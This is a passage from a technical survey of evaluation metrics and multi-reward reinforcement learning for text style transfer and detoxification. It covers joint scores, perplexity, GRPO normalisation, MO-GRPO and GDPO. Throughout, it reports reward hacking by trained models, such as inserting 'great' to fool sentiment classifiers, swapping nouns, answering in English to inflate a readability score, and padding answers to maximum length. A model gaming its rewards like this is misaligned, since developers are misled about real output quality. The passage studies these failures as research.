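The correction goes in the right direction but is too weak for literature, since the baseline's rewrites still score higher than real literary sentences. The penalty for very predictable text is also mild. The overall score takes a cube root, so cutting the fluency term from 67 to 38 lowers the overall score by only 17%.

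The constants also depend on the language model that computes the perplexity. Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that they had not trained on reviews, and human rewrites of Yelp sentences had a perplexity of 236, which would score zero under Pang and Gimpel's formula. Placing the formula's peak at the perplexity of real text from each dataset, measured with the same language model, would be more sensible.

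### One odd word in an average

Perplexity can also miss an obvious mistake, such as the "great" that Liu and colleagues' policy inserted at the start of Yelp reviews. Suppose a review has 12 tokens and a perplexity of 200. A language model trained on reviews might expect "great" as the first word one time in 50, since many reviews do start that way. The misfit then appears at the next word, which might become ten times less likely than before. The new perplexity is

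$$\left(200^{12}\cdot 50\cdot 10\right)^{1/13} \approx 215$$

An error that any reader would notice raises perplexity by about 7%, and making the rest of the sentence slightly more predictable could cancel that increase.

Liu and colleagues' discriminator scores the sentence as a whole, so one misplaced word can be enough for it to recognise an output as machine-generated. Adding both the discriminator and the perplexity reward lowered perplexity from 348 to 292 and raised style accuracy and similarity to the source by about two points each. The lower perplexity is weak evidence of better writing, because Liu and colleagues included perplexity in the reward and also used it to help choose which version of the model to keep.

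*A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that edits a sentence by inserting, replacing or deleting one word at a time. The fluency reward is the probability of the new word alone, given the words before and after it. Because this isn't averaged over the sentence, high probabilities for the other words can't make up for an odd one.

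Human raters gave this system 4.39 out of 5 for fluency on Yelp, the highest of the five systems they compared. The editing method may partly explain the score, since it leaves most of the source untouched, and the published ablations don't isolate the effect of the fluency reward. Some outputs are still strange, such as "staffed by great teenagers that do delightfully understand customer service". Each new word is plausible in its place, but a reviewer wouldn't write the sentence as a whole.

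A reward for probable words can also favour the same few common ones. Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid turning both "delicious" and "caring" into "bad", so they added a reward for replacements from which the system can recover the original word. This encourages it to replace "delicious" with "bland" and "caring" with "unconcerned".

### Comparing the remedies

A grammaticality classifier fixes the problem of scale because its score lies between 0 and 1. One terrible sentence can't dominate, and text that is already acceptable gains little from becoming more predictable. But grammatical text can still be unnatural, as in "Really great and great service". A classifier trained on standard English might also reject a good rewrite in the style of a tweet.

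Likelihood training has the best evidence from human evaluation, in both DualRL and the news summaries. It raises the probability the policy gives to each word of a well-written sentence, whereas a fluency score only rates what the policy produces. However, it needs suitable target sentences, and poor artificial pairs can teach the wrong rewrite. Luo and colleagues found that the pairs from their template system weren't good enough for the later stages of training, so they generated new ones.

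A KL penalty needs no target sentences. Unlike perplexity, it adds up a sentence's changes from the starting model without dividing by length, so a word that the starting model would rarely have used adds as much to the penalty in a long sentence as in a short one.

This protection depends on starting with a fluent model, so it suits current language models better than it would have suited DualRL, which started from the outputs of a template system. Even with a fluent model, the protection is incomplete. It prevented the worst of the stray brackets and HTML tags in the mathematics experiments on gradient regularisation, but not the ellipses in Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues' translations. Researchers can also combine it with the other remedies, since a penalty on change and a score for grammar catch different faults.

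### Fluency problems in larger models

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compared different rewards for training the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 to answer questions and follow instructions. It trained a separate copy with each reward, using GRPO with a KL penalty. The rewards were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare an answer with a reference; a general reward model trained on pairs of better and worse answers; and PrefBERT, a small model trained on quality ratings. Four of the researchers rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

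| Reward | Repeated word pairs | Words per answer | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.69% | 194 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.59% | 182 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 4.55% | 180 | 3.23 |
| General reward model | 4.18% | 710 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 4.34% | 258 | 3.36 |

The ROUGE reward that had reduced the 2017 summaries to fragments did much less damage here. Human ratings stayed close to the starting model's, although repetition nearly doubled and the answers became more generic. For example, when asked to categorise several AI technologies, the model defined each one instead. The ROUGE score rose by only 0.05 during training, so this was a mild test of over-optimisation. The reference answers may also have contributed to the repetition, because a model trained to imitate them directly had a repetition rate of 8.29%.

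The general reward model gave higher rewards to longer answers, and within 60 training steps the policy was writing answers of the maximum length. Raters disliked these answers, even though they had the lowest repetition rate in the table.

PrefBERT produced the best-rated answers of the trained models, but it also raised the share using Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, from 29% to 81%. Raters often found these answers easier to read, but a restaurant review rewritten in bullet points would sound unnatural.

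Current models can still break down completely under reward training, as Qwen3-4B did when it produced strings of symbols in its stories. But in the Qwen2.5 experiments, the text mostly became less concise, varied and natural. These experiments didn't involve style transfer, but a policy trained to rewrite text could develop the same habits. Perplexity would be a poor safeguard, because stock phrases and repetition are easy to predict and can improve the score.

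## What joint scores reveal and what they miss

No single score is a safe basis for comparing systems, so researchers sometimes combine style, content and fluency into one joint score. A system then can't come first by doing well on only one of them. How much protection this gives depends on whether researchers average each score across all outputs and then multiply the averages, or multiply the three scores for each output and then average the results.

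Let $s_i$, $c_i$ and $f_i$ be the style, content and fluency scores of the $i$-th of $N$ rewrites, each between 0 and 1, and let a bar stand for an average over all $N$. The corpus-level geometric mean (GM) averages first:

$$GM = \left(\bar{s}\cdot\bar{c}\cdot\bar{f}\right)^{1/3}$$

The sentence-level joint score (J) multiplies first:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \cdot c_i \cdot f_i$$

Suppose a system has to make two complaints positive. It leaves "The food is disgusting" unchanged and rewrites "The host was rude" as "I love this hair salon". The first output scores 0 for style and 1 for content, the second scores 1 for style and 0 for content, and both score 1 for fluency. The averages are 0.5 for style, 0.5 for content and 1 for fluency, so GM is 0.63, but J is 0 because each output scores 0 for either style or content. A system whose two fluent rewrites each scored 0.5 for style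 and 0.5 for content would have the same GM but a J of 0.25.

### The geometric mean and its thresholds

For the geometric mean, Krishna and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues, which introduced the Unpaired system. Xu and colleagues scored style with a classifier and content with BLEU. Their joint score left out fluency because they had no automatic score for it.

Pang and Gimpel's version, which adds fluency and a minimum for each score, agreed with human preferences on 258 of 300 pairs of rewrites (86%). They probably tested the formula on the same pairs they used to fit its four constants, so this figure may overstate how well it would predict new preferences. They describe fitting the constants to 300 pairs from both of their datasets and testing on 300 pairs, 150 from each, and don't mention a separate test set.

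Four constants are too few to encode 300 choices, so agreement on similar new pairs might not be much lower. But the tested rewrites came from four related models with nearly equal style accuracy, between 0.80 and 0.82 on Yelp, so the test is weak evidence about systems that differ widely in style accuracy.

Pang and Gimpel also use the formula differently from how it was tested. The annotators compared individual sentences, and the formula is written for a single sentence. But the scores in the results table can be reproduced from each model's averages. For the baseline on Yelp, $(81.8-63)\times(71.9-71)\times(97-37.3)$ is about 1,010, and the cube root is 10.0, the published score. The models are therefore ranked by a corpus-level measure, although the human preferences support a sentence-level one.

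### A system that never rewrites anything

Of the 23 style-transfer papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, only five combined their scores into an overall result for each system. Three of the five averaged each automatic score over the test set and then combined the averages. Three had people rate each output on several qualities and then combined each output's ratings. The DualRL paper did both. No paper combined automatic scores sentence by sentence.

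To show the danger of averaging each metric before combining them, Krishna and colleagues built a system that does no rewriting. It either returns its input unchanged or picks a random sentence in the target style. They tuned the probability of copying on validation data, to 0.4 for formality and 0.5 for Shakespeare.

They compared this copy-or-retrieve system with two real ones: UNMT, which adapts unsupervised machine translation, and DLSM, a 2020 model that was then the state of the art on both datasets. They also tested their own system, STRAP, which paraphrases a sentence to remove its style and then rewrites the paraphrase in the target style. Classifiers score each output 0 or 1 for style and 0 or 1 for fluency. Content is scored by embedding similarity to a human rewrite, so unchanged copies don't score 100. The table gives the formality results in percent, with an added column for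 the product of the three averages (GM cubed).

| System | Style | Content | Fluency | GM | Product of averages | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy everything | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Copy or retrieve | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 44.4 | 45.5 |
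| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

The copy-or-retrieve system scores slightly higher than both UNMT and DLSM on GM, even though a system that never rewrites anything should not come close. On J, it scores far below both. On Shakespeare, its GM of 51.6 is higher than UNMT's 50.8 but lower than DLSM's 53.5, and its J is 4.1, against 14.6 for UNMT and 16.3 for DLSM. STRAP scores highest on both measures and both datasets, so Krishna and colleagues' case for their own system doesn't depend on the measure they proposed.

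The published figures also show why mixing copied and retrieved sentences works so well. The scores for copies and for the mixture imply that the retrieved sentences average about 95 for style and 11 for content. Copying everything gives a GM of 33.3 and retrieving everything would give about 46, but the mixture gets 58.9. J can't rise this way, because the J of a mixture is the weighted average of the J scores of its parts.

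A reward that scores each output separately doesn't have this loophole either. The risk arises when researchers use a corpus-level score to choose between checkpoints, settings or finished systems.

### Measuring the gap

For two scores, the difference between multiplying first and averaging first is exactly their covariance:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i c_i = \bar{s}\,\bar{c} + \text{Cov}(s,c)$$

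The covariance is the average of $(s_i-\bar{s})(c_i-\bar{c})$. It is negative when outputs with above-average style tend to have below-average content. With three scores, there is a term for each pair and one more for all three together:

$$J = \bar{s}\,\bar{c}\,\bar{f} + \bar{f}\,\text{Cov}(s,c) + \bar{c}\,\text{Cov}(s,f) + \bar{s}\,\text{Cov}(c,f) + \kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average of $(s_i-\bar{s})(c_i-\bar{c})(f_i-\bar{f})$.

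For the copy-or-retrieve system on formality, the product of the averages is $0.589 \times 0.389 \times 0.891 = 0.204$, and J is 0.073. The covariance of style and content explains almost the whole gap. Copies make up 0.4 of the outputs and retrieved sentences 0.6, so the covariance due to the difference between the two groups is

$$0.4 \times 0.6 \times (0.052-0.947) \times (0.801-0.114) \approx -0.148$$

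Multiplying by the average fluency of 0.891 gives about −0.131, and adding this to 0.204 gives 0.073.

For UNMT, the same two numbers are 0.202 and 0.200. Its average scores are no better than the copy-or-retrieve system's, but its high scores for style, content and fluency are not concentrated in different sentences. Comparing GM cubed with J is therefore a simple way to detect a system whose good qualities rarely occur in the same sentence. On Shakespeare, UNMT's J is slightly higher than the product of its averages (0.146 against 0.131), so its good qualities coincide a little more often than they would by chance.

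There can be a problem even when the gap is small, because positive and negative terms can cancel out and the scores may be too crude to detect it. Krishna and colleagues also had people judge whether 150 of each system's formality rewrites were paraphrases of their sources. For UNMT, the classifier labelled 77.3% as having the right style, and people judged 22.7% to be paraphrases. If the two were unrelated, 17.5% would meet both criteria, but only 14.7% did. The difference is only about four sentences, but DLSM had a similar shortfall, and so did both systems on Shakespeare.

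The comparison also requires scores that are averages over sentences. Corpus-level BLEU is not such an average, because it is calculated from word counts pooled over the whole test set. When it is the content score, the difference between GM cubed and J is no longer a covariance.

The copy-or-retrieve system can still beat other systems on J. Krishna and colleagues also scored the outputs of ten earlier systems on the family and relationships section of GYAFC. The copy-or-retrieve system's J of 8.5 was higher than that of eight of the ten. The other two, a 2018 version of UNMT and DualRL, scored 22.1 and 21.7. Copying everything scored 6.4, which was higher than seven of the ten.

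The eight losing systems lose mainly on fluency. The classifier accepted at most 35% of the outputs from each of seven of them, whereas the copy-or-retrieve system returns only sentences that people wrote. When J leaves out fluency, eight of the ten real systems beat the copy-or-retrieve system. An unreadable rewrite may well be as useless to a reader as no rewrite, but J alone does not show which of these failures a system has.

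### Joint scores for the gamed models

The joint score J is low when content, style and fluency are each achieved in different sentences. It can miss gaming, which produces sentences that seem to have all three qualities at once, such as "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one".

Liu and colleagues published style accuracy and BLEU for the models that gamed their classifiers and for the repaired versions. They did not combine the two scores, but the geometric mean of each pair is easy to calculate.

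| Model | Style accuracy | BLEU against human rewrites | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, gaming | 95.2 | 20.7 | 44.4 |
| Yelp, repaired | 94.2 | 20.7 | 44.2 |
| Amazon, gaming | 83.2 | 29.0 | 49.1 |
| Amazon, repaired | 62.2 | 30.1 | 43.3 |

On both datasets, the gaming model has a higher joint score than the repaired model. The difference on Yelp is negligible, but a useful measure would have put the repaired model well ahead. On Amazon, the gaming model leads by almost six points, because replacing nouns with "game" and "phone" raised accuracy by 21 points and lowered BLEU by only about one point.

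On Yelp, the gaming model did have worse perplexity than the repaired one, at 353 compared with 292. The cube root of accuracy times BLEU divided by perplexity would be about 6% higher for the repaired model. But these differences can reveal the gaming only when the repaired model is available for comparison. The gaming model's perplexity was better than before reward training, and so was its geometric mean, which had been 41.4.

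J would not necessarily do better, because adding "great" gives a higher embedding similarity than replacing a word. For a complaint about the restaurant Wendy's, the output with "great" added has a similarity of 97.5, while the repaired model's output has 84.9. If the style and fluency classifiers accepted both outputs, the worse one would get the higher J score.

A strict fluency classifier might reject "great wendy 's has been know to be cheap", and the sentence would then add nothing to the joint score. Such a classifier wouldn't help much on Amazon, because a sentence with a swapped noun can still be grammatical.

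If a policy is trained on the product of the same three scores, J is its average reward on the test inputs. A high J then shows that the policy learned to get high reward on new sentences, but a policy that had learned a reliable way to game the scores would also get a high J.

Human ratings suggest that the problem extends beyond deliberately exposed failures. On the Amazon dataset, Tag&Gen has a higher geometric mean of accuracy and BLEU than the repaired model (47.0 against 43.3). But Liu and colleagues' raters scored the repaired model higher on average over style, content and fluency (2.26 against 2.19), a small but statistically significant difference.

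The ranking is even stranger when BLEU compares outputs with their sources. The human rewrites then have a geometric mean of 39.9 on Yelp and 41.5 on Amazon, while every system that Liu and colleagues tested scores above 50.

### Pass marks, partial credit and scale

Krishna and colleagues scored style and fluency as pass or fail, and gave a sentence that failed either a joint score of zero. An unchanged copy usually fails on style, so it usually scores zero. Once a sentence passes, raising a classifier's confidence doesn't increase its score, which removes one reason to pile up stylistic words. But a rewrite just below the threshold gets the same zero as nonsense, and a single classifier error can give a good sentence a zero.

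Such mistakes are common when the target style is unusual. Krishna and colleagues' fluency classifier classified only 48.2% of real sentences by James Joyce and 40.2% of real Romantic poetry as fluent. A system that imitated the Romantic poets perfectly would therefore have a J of about 40 at most. STRAP's imitations of Joyce passed 79.8% of the time, more often than Joyce's own sentences. Selecting systems by J would favour imitations in more conventional English.

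Graded scores avoid the sharp threshold but give partial credit for failures. If a style classifier gives an unchanged complaint a 0.1 probability of being positive, the copy receives a tenth of its content and fluency scores instead of nothing.

J also depends on where each scale starts. Doubling every content score would double J for all systems and leave their order unchanged, but adding a constant to every content score can change the order. In Krishna and colleagues' formality experiment, the retrieved sentences averaged about 0.11 for content. Suppose another measure gave 0.6 to unrelated sentences, so that every content score $c$ became $0.6+0.4c$. If style and fluency are independent within each system, J would be about 0.34 for the copy-or-retrieve system and 0.33 for both UNMT and DLSM, so multiplying sentence by sentence would no longer expose the trick.

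Subtracting a minimum, as Pang and Gimpel did, deals with this problem but makes the result very sensitive to the value chosen. On Yelp, their best model had the same style accuracy as the baseline and 12% higher similarity (0.805 against 0.719). After they subtracted 0.71, its similarity factor was more than ten times the baseline's, and its GM was 22.8 against 10.0. If they had subtracted 0.72, the baseline's score would have been zero. People also saw a clear improvement, finding the better model closer in meaning in 54.5% of comparisons and further away in only 2.5%.

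### Detoxification contests

The clearest current use of J is in text detoxification, which means rewriting an offensive sentence as a neutral one with the same meaning. PAN, a series of contests on text analysis, held a detoxification task in nine languages in 2024 and expanded it to 15 in 2025. The dataset paper *SynthDetoxM* (2025) also ranks systems with PAN's 2024 formula.

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) defines J as the average product of three graded scores. Style is the probability that a classifier assigns to "non-toxic", and content is the embedding similarity between output and source. The third score, called fluency, is ChrF1, which measures how many short runs of characters the output shares with a human rewrite, so it penalises a fluent sentence that uses different words from that rewrite.

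The organisers based the final ranking on human judgement, using 100 offensive sentences per language. For style, annotators saw the source and the rewrite in random order and said which was more toxic. A rewrite scored 1 if the source was more toxic, 0.5 if neither was more toxic and 0 if the rewrite was. For content, annotators said whether the two texts meant the same thing. For fluency, a rewrite scored 1 if it was at least as fluent as its source and 0 otherwise. The organisers multiplied the three scores for each pair and averaged the products.

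Even this human version of J gives partial credit to a system that returns its input unchanged. The copy has the same meaning as the source and is equally fluent, so if annotators judged neither text more toxic, it would score $0.5 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.5$. It would score zero if the style score required an improvement.

At least one leading team placed similarly in the automatic and human rankings. *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's system came first on automatic J with 0.52 and second on human J with 0.74. The top two automatic scores on CodaLab's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox 2024)* leaderboard were 0.523 and 0.515, so a swap between first and second place would not be surprising. One team's result is also weak evidence of how well the two rankings agree overall.

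Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, comparing individual outputs instead of systems. They tested three versions of J on 16,600 human-scored rewrites from 20 systems in the 2024 contest. The 2024 formula had the lowest correlation with human joint scores in all nine languages.

ChrF was a large part of the problem, because it barely correlated with human fluency ratings in five of the languages, including English. Protasov and colleagues replaced it with XCOMET-lite, a neural-network translation metric that uses the source, the output and a human rewrite. They also changed the other two scores to use the human rewrite. This version had the highest correlation in five languages. In the other four, a simpler product of XCOMET-lite and the new style score did best.

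The better joint score had a weaker content measure in five languages, where plain similarity to the source agreed with people best, ahead of the new measure that also used the reference. Protasov and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour rewrites that stay close to the source's wording. Their correlations are for individual outputs, so they don't show how accurately each version of the score would rank whole systems.

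The 2025 contest adopted the changes. Its style score is 0 if the classifier rates a rewrite as more toxic than its source and 1 if it rates the rewrite as less toxic than the human one. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* explains that human rewrites may still contain some toxicity. This ceiling is also useful because a system gains nothing by pushing the classifier's score beyond the human level. But it requires a human rewrite for every test sentence, which training without paired examples does not provide.

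The new formula also raised the scores. The 2025 organisers used a strong mT0 model from the previous year as a baseline, and it appears to be the system that Rykov and colleagues built. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) gives the baseline's average J as 0.675 on the languages with training pairs, compared with 0.52 for Rykov and colleagues' system in 2024. Most or all of this 30% increase probably comes from the formula rather than from any improvement in the model.

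The 2025 contest had a second leaderboard based on language-model judges instead of a human ranking. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on earlier human ratings, and for most languages it judged content and toxicity better than larger models without this training. The same approach failed for fluency. Of 12,279 training examples, 11,295 had the higher fluency label, and the fine-tuned models learned to give every sentence that label. Fluency scores from ready-made models, including GPT-4.1 mini, had correlations below 0.35 with human ratings in every language. Multiplying the scores can hide a fluency judge's failure to tell sentences apart, because a factor that is always 1 doesn't change the product.

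### Component scores beside the joint score

Two systems can have the same joint score for different reasons. On Pang and Gimpel's literature dataset, four of the eight models have a GM of 12.8. Two of these have perplexities of 49.9 and 63.2, and people found the first more fluent in 40.8% of comparisons and the second in 13.3%. The second model's slightly higher style accuracy and similarity offset its weaker fluency in the GM.

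J can hide similar differences. Krishna and colleagues ran STRAP on 11 styles and got a J of 19.6 when it always chose the most probable word and 20.7 when it chose with some randomness. The randomness raised style accuracy from 40.1% to 48.4% but lowered fluency from 78.4% to 71.1%. The more random version might suit someone generating varied examples of a style, but a writing assistant would probably need the more fluent one.

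Separate scores are still needed even when people judge overall quality. Krishna and colleagues argue that a single overall rating is more biased than a combination of independent ratings, and that asking people which of two systems they prefer gives no absolute score that later work can use. Judging overall quality also requires annotators who know the target style.

Component averages can't show whether the same sentences are good in every respect, so they are most useful alongside J. Publishing the outputs is even more useful, because it lets others replace a weak score with a better one. Krishna and colleagues could rescore ten earlier systems on formality because Luo and colleagues had released their own outputs and those of competing systems.

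## Keeping one score from dominating training

A joint score can hide which quality a system has neglected, and this can also happen within each training update. GRPO uses the scores of a group of outputs to give each output one number, the advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that output. A score that varies a lot within the group can outweigh one that varies little, even if the second matters more.

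### How the most variable score takes over

With several rewards, GRPO adds them up for each output before it normalises the total by the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_g = \frac{\sum_i R_i(o_g) - \text{mean}\left(\sum_i R_i\right)}{\text{std}\left(\sum_i R_i\right)}$$

Here $o_g$ is the $g$-th output in the group and $R_i$ is the $i$-th reward. The table applies the formula to invented scores for three rewrites of "The food is disgusting". The content scores are close together, as they probably would be if they came from comparing the averaged word embeddings of such short reviews.

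| Rewrite | Content | Style | Sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each score is normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is delicious" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 | +0.83 | +0.42 |
| "The movie is great" | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.67 | +0.58 | −0.34 |
| Unchanged copy | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 | −1.41 | −0.08 |

GRPO would make "The movie is great" more likely, although it has the lowest content score of the three. Style scores range from 0.02 to 0.97 and content scores only from 0.70 to 1.00, so differences in the sum come mostly from style. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the sum but doesn't change the relative influence of style and content.

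Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure each reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For a large group, this is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the reward, $\sigma$ is that of the sum, and $X_i$ adds up the reward's covariances with all the others. If the rewards are independent, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation is simply $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Take two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+25}$, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Nothing in the formula depends on which reward matters more.

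Conflict between the rewards makes the imbalance worse. If the correlation between the same two rewards is −0.5, the formula gives −0.33 for the less variable one and 0.98 for the other, so training pushes the less variable score down.

The remedy in MO-GRPO is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results:

$$A_g^{\text{MO}} = \sum_i \frac{R_i(o_g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

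Both correlations are now 0.71 if the rewards are independent and 0.50 if they conflict as above. In the restaurant example, the update would now discourage "The movie is great", but it would hardly discourage the unchanged copy, because the copy's perfect content score counts for as much as its failure on style.

Normalising each score separately also removes differences of scale. Multiplying a score by ten, or adding a constant to it, does not change the advantage. Any weights must therefore be applied after normalisation, which would cancel them if they were applied before.

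RLPrompt, which trains only the prompt, also normalises rewards, but this doesn't balance the content and style scores. Deng and colleagues add the two scores, then convert the sum into a z-score for each input, the same calculation GRPO uses. They did this to make different inputs comparable, since some sentences need only a small edit and earn high rewards easily. In five runs on Yelp, training with this step was steadier and reached higher rewards, while training without it easily collapsed until they adjusted the reward's scale by hand.

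### Readable translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues tested their method on English-to-Japanese translation. One reward was BLEURT, the learned translation metric that had given an undeserved high score to a repeated hotel review. The other was jReadability, a formula that gives high scores to easy Japanese. They trained three small language models and had GPT-4o-mini compare each model's translations from before and after training.

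| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

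Readability varied more than BLEURT, and GRPO raised readability but lowered BLEURT in all three models. With GRPO, Llama sometimes rephrased the source in simpler English instead of translating it, because the readability formula penalises difficult Japanese words and English text contains none. One such output scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO version of the same sentence was in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT, although it mistranslated "working from home" as "homework".

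The English output has the higher total, 1.56 against 1.09, and normalising each score separately may not reverse that. Across the test set, Llama's BLEURT scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09, depending on the type of text, and its readability scores had one of 0.16 to 0.23. If the spread within a group is similar, the English output gains more standard deviations in readability than it loses in BLEURT. MO-GRPO would then reduce the net gain from the trick but not eliminate it.

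Sampling more outputs per sentence strengthened the effect. With Sarashina, going from two samples to six raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its BLEURT score from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores barely changed.

Several results complicate the case against GRPO. The judge preferred the GRPO version of Sarashina to the untrained model 66.0% of the time, so a lower BLEURT score did not mean a worse translation overall. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, showed no clear trade-off, because GRPO raised its readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left BLEURT at 0.68. Llama-3-8B lost only 0.02 on BLEURT, but it began at 0.59 for BLEURT and 0.89 for readability, almost the same scores as the smaller Llama after GRPO. It may have been answering in English before training.

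The judge preferred the output of Qwen2.5-3B trained with MO-GRPO 88.8% of the time. This is the most striking win rate and the hardest to explain, because the model's two training scores were almost unchanged. The rewards barely measured whatever the judge preferred, and Ichihara and colleagues had no human ratings to check the judge against.

They also tried a simpler fix, estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once on an older dataset and keeping those values throughout training. This also prevented the gaming, with slightly lower scores than MO-GRPO. Giving each reward a sensible scale therefore seems to matter more than recalculating that scale for every group. But the right scale depends on the text. Llama's average readability, for example, was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

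### When equal influence is the wrong influence

Normalising each score separately gives them all the same influence. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable. Both conditions are common in style transfer. For example, a sentiment classifier that has learned to associate "game" with bad reviews should count less than an accurate content measure.

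When rewards have equal influence, training can also achieve very little. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues rewarded answers for a quality score that tends to favour long text and for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they started. The researchers regard this as the best outcome when two important rewards conflict.

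Separate normalisation causes a further problem once a policy already scores high on one of the measures. Suppose three rewrites have style probabilities of 0.971, 0.972 and 0.973. No reader could tell them apart on style, and the differences are probably noise in the classifier. Separate normalisation turns them into −1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same values that content scores of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 would receive. The policy therefore still has a strong incentive to raise a style score that is already high, which is how over-optimisation starts. In a plain sum of the raw scores, those differences would have almost no effect.

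*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this point for any reward that GRPO normalises. The minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the noise in the reward stays the same, halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum.

Normalising the sum of the rewards doesn't avoid the problem. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and GRPO then divides by a standard deviation close to zero. Content and style rewards often conflict in this way.

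Leaving out the division doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, leaves every correlation in the formula unchanged, because dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number doesn't change their relative sizes. With Llama, the judge preferred Dr. GRPO's translations to the untrained model's only 42.6% of the time. The division can also be useful. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it adjusts the size of each step to how sharply the objective curves for that prompt. On mathematics problems, it helped most in the middle of training and less at the beginning and end.

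### GDPO and rewards of unequal difficulty

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. Its main argument for separate normalisation is that GRPO can lose information. Suppose an output can pass two checks, each worth one point, and the policy writes two outputs per question. If the outputs score 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if they score 0 and 2, even though the better output passed both checks. Separate normalisation makes the signal twice as strong for scores of 0 and 2 as for 0 and 1.

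In another example from Liu, Dong and colleagues, two of three outputs pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. All three have a total of 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. Their own method gets none either, contrary to what they state, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. Such ties matter less for style transfer, where most scores are continuous. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, shows that outputs with the same total generally get different advantages when continuous rewards are normalised separately.

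GDPO beat GRPO in most of the comparisons. On a tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs when trained with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In the same test, leaving out the division by the standard deviation produced a model that never used the correct format.

For mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a set of competition problems.

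| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |

Separate normalisation probably explains much of the improvement in length, because it increases the penalty for rare failures. If one answer in a group of 16 is too long, its normalised length score is −3.9. Under GRPO, the same failure contributes only about −1.7, assuming that half the answers are correct and that length and correctness are independent. The harsher penalty does no harm here because a token count is never wrong. But a style classifier that wrongly rejected one good rewrite in a group of 16 would give that rewrite the same penalty.

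GDPO didn't stop the easier reward from dominating early in training. With both methods, the models learned within about 100 steps to keep their answers short, while accuracy dropped. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, and the length limit clearly loosened only at 0.25.

### Changing the weights during training

Scores change as the policy learns, so a fixed weight may not suit all of training. Liu and May therefore reset the powers in their weighted product, $R = s^{\alpha}c^{\beta}f^{\gamma}$, before each round. The logarithm of this product is a sum of the scores' logarithms, weighted by the powers, so the score whose logarithm varies most has the most influence on which rewrite wins.

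They choose the powers by counting "reversals", pairs in which the preferred rewrite has the lower score on a given quality:

1. With the powers for content and fluency at 1, find the smallest whole-number power for style that gives style fewer reversals than either of the others.
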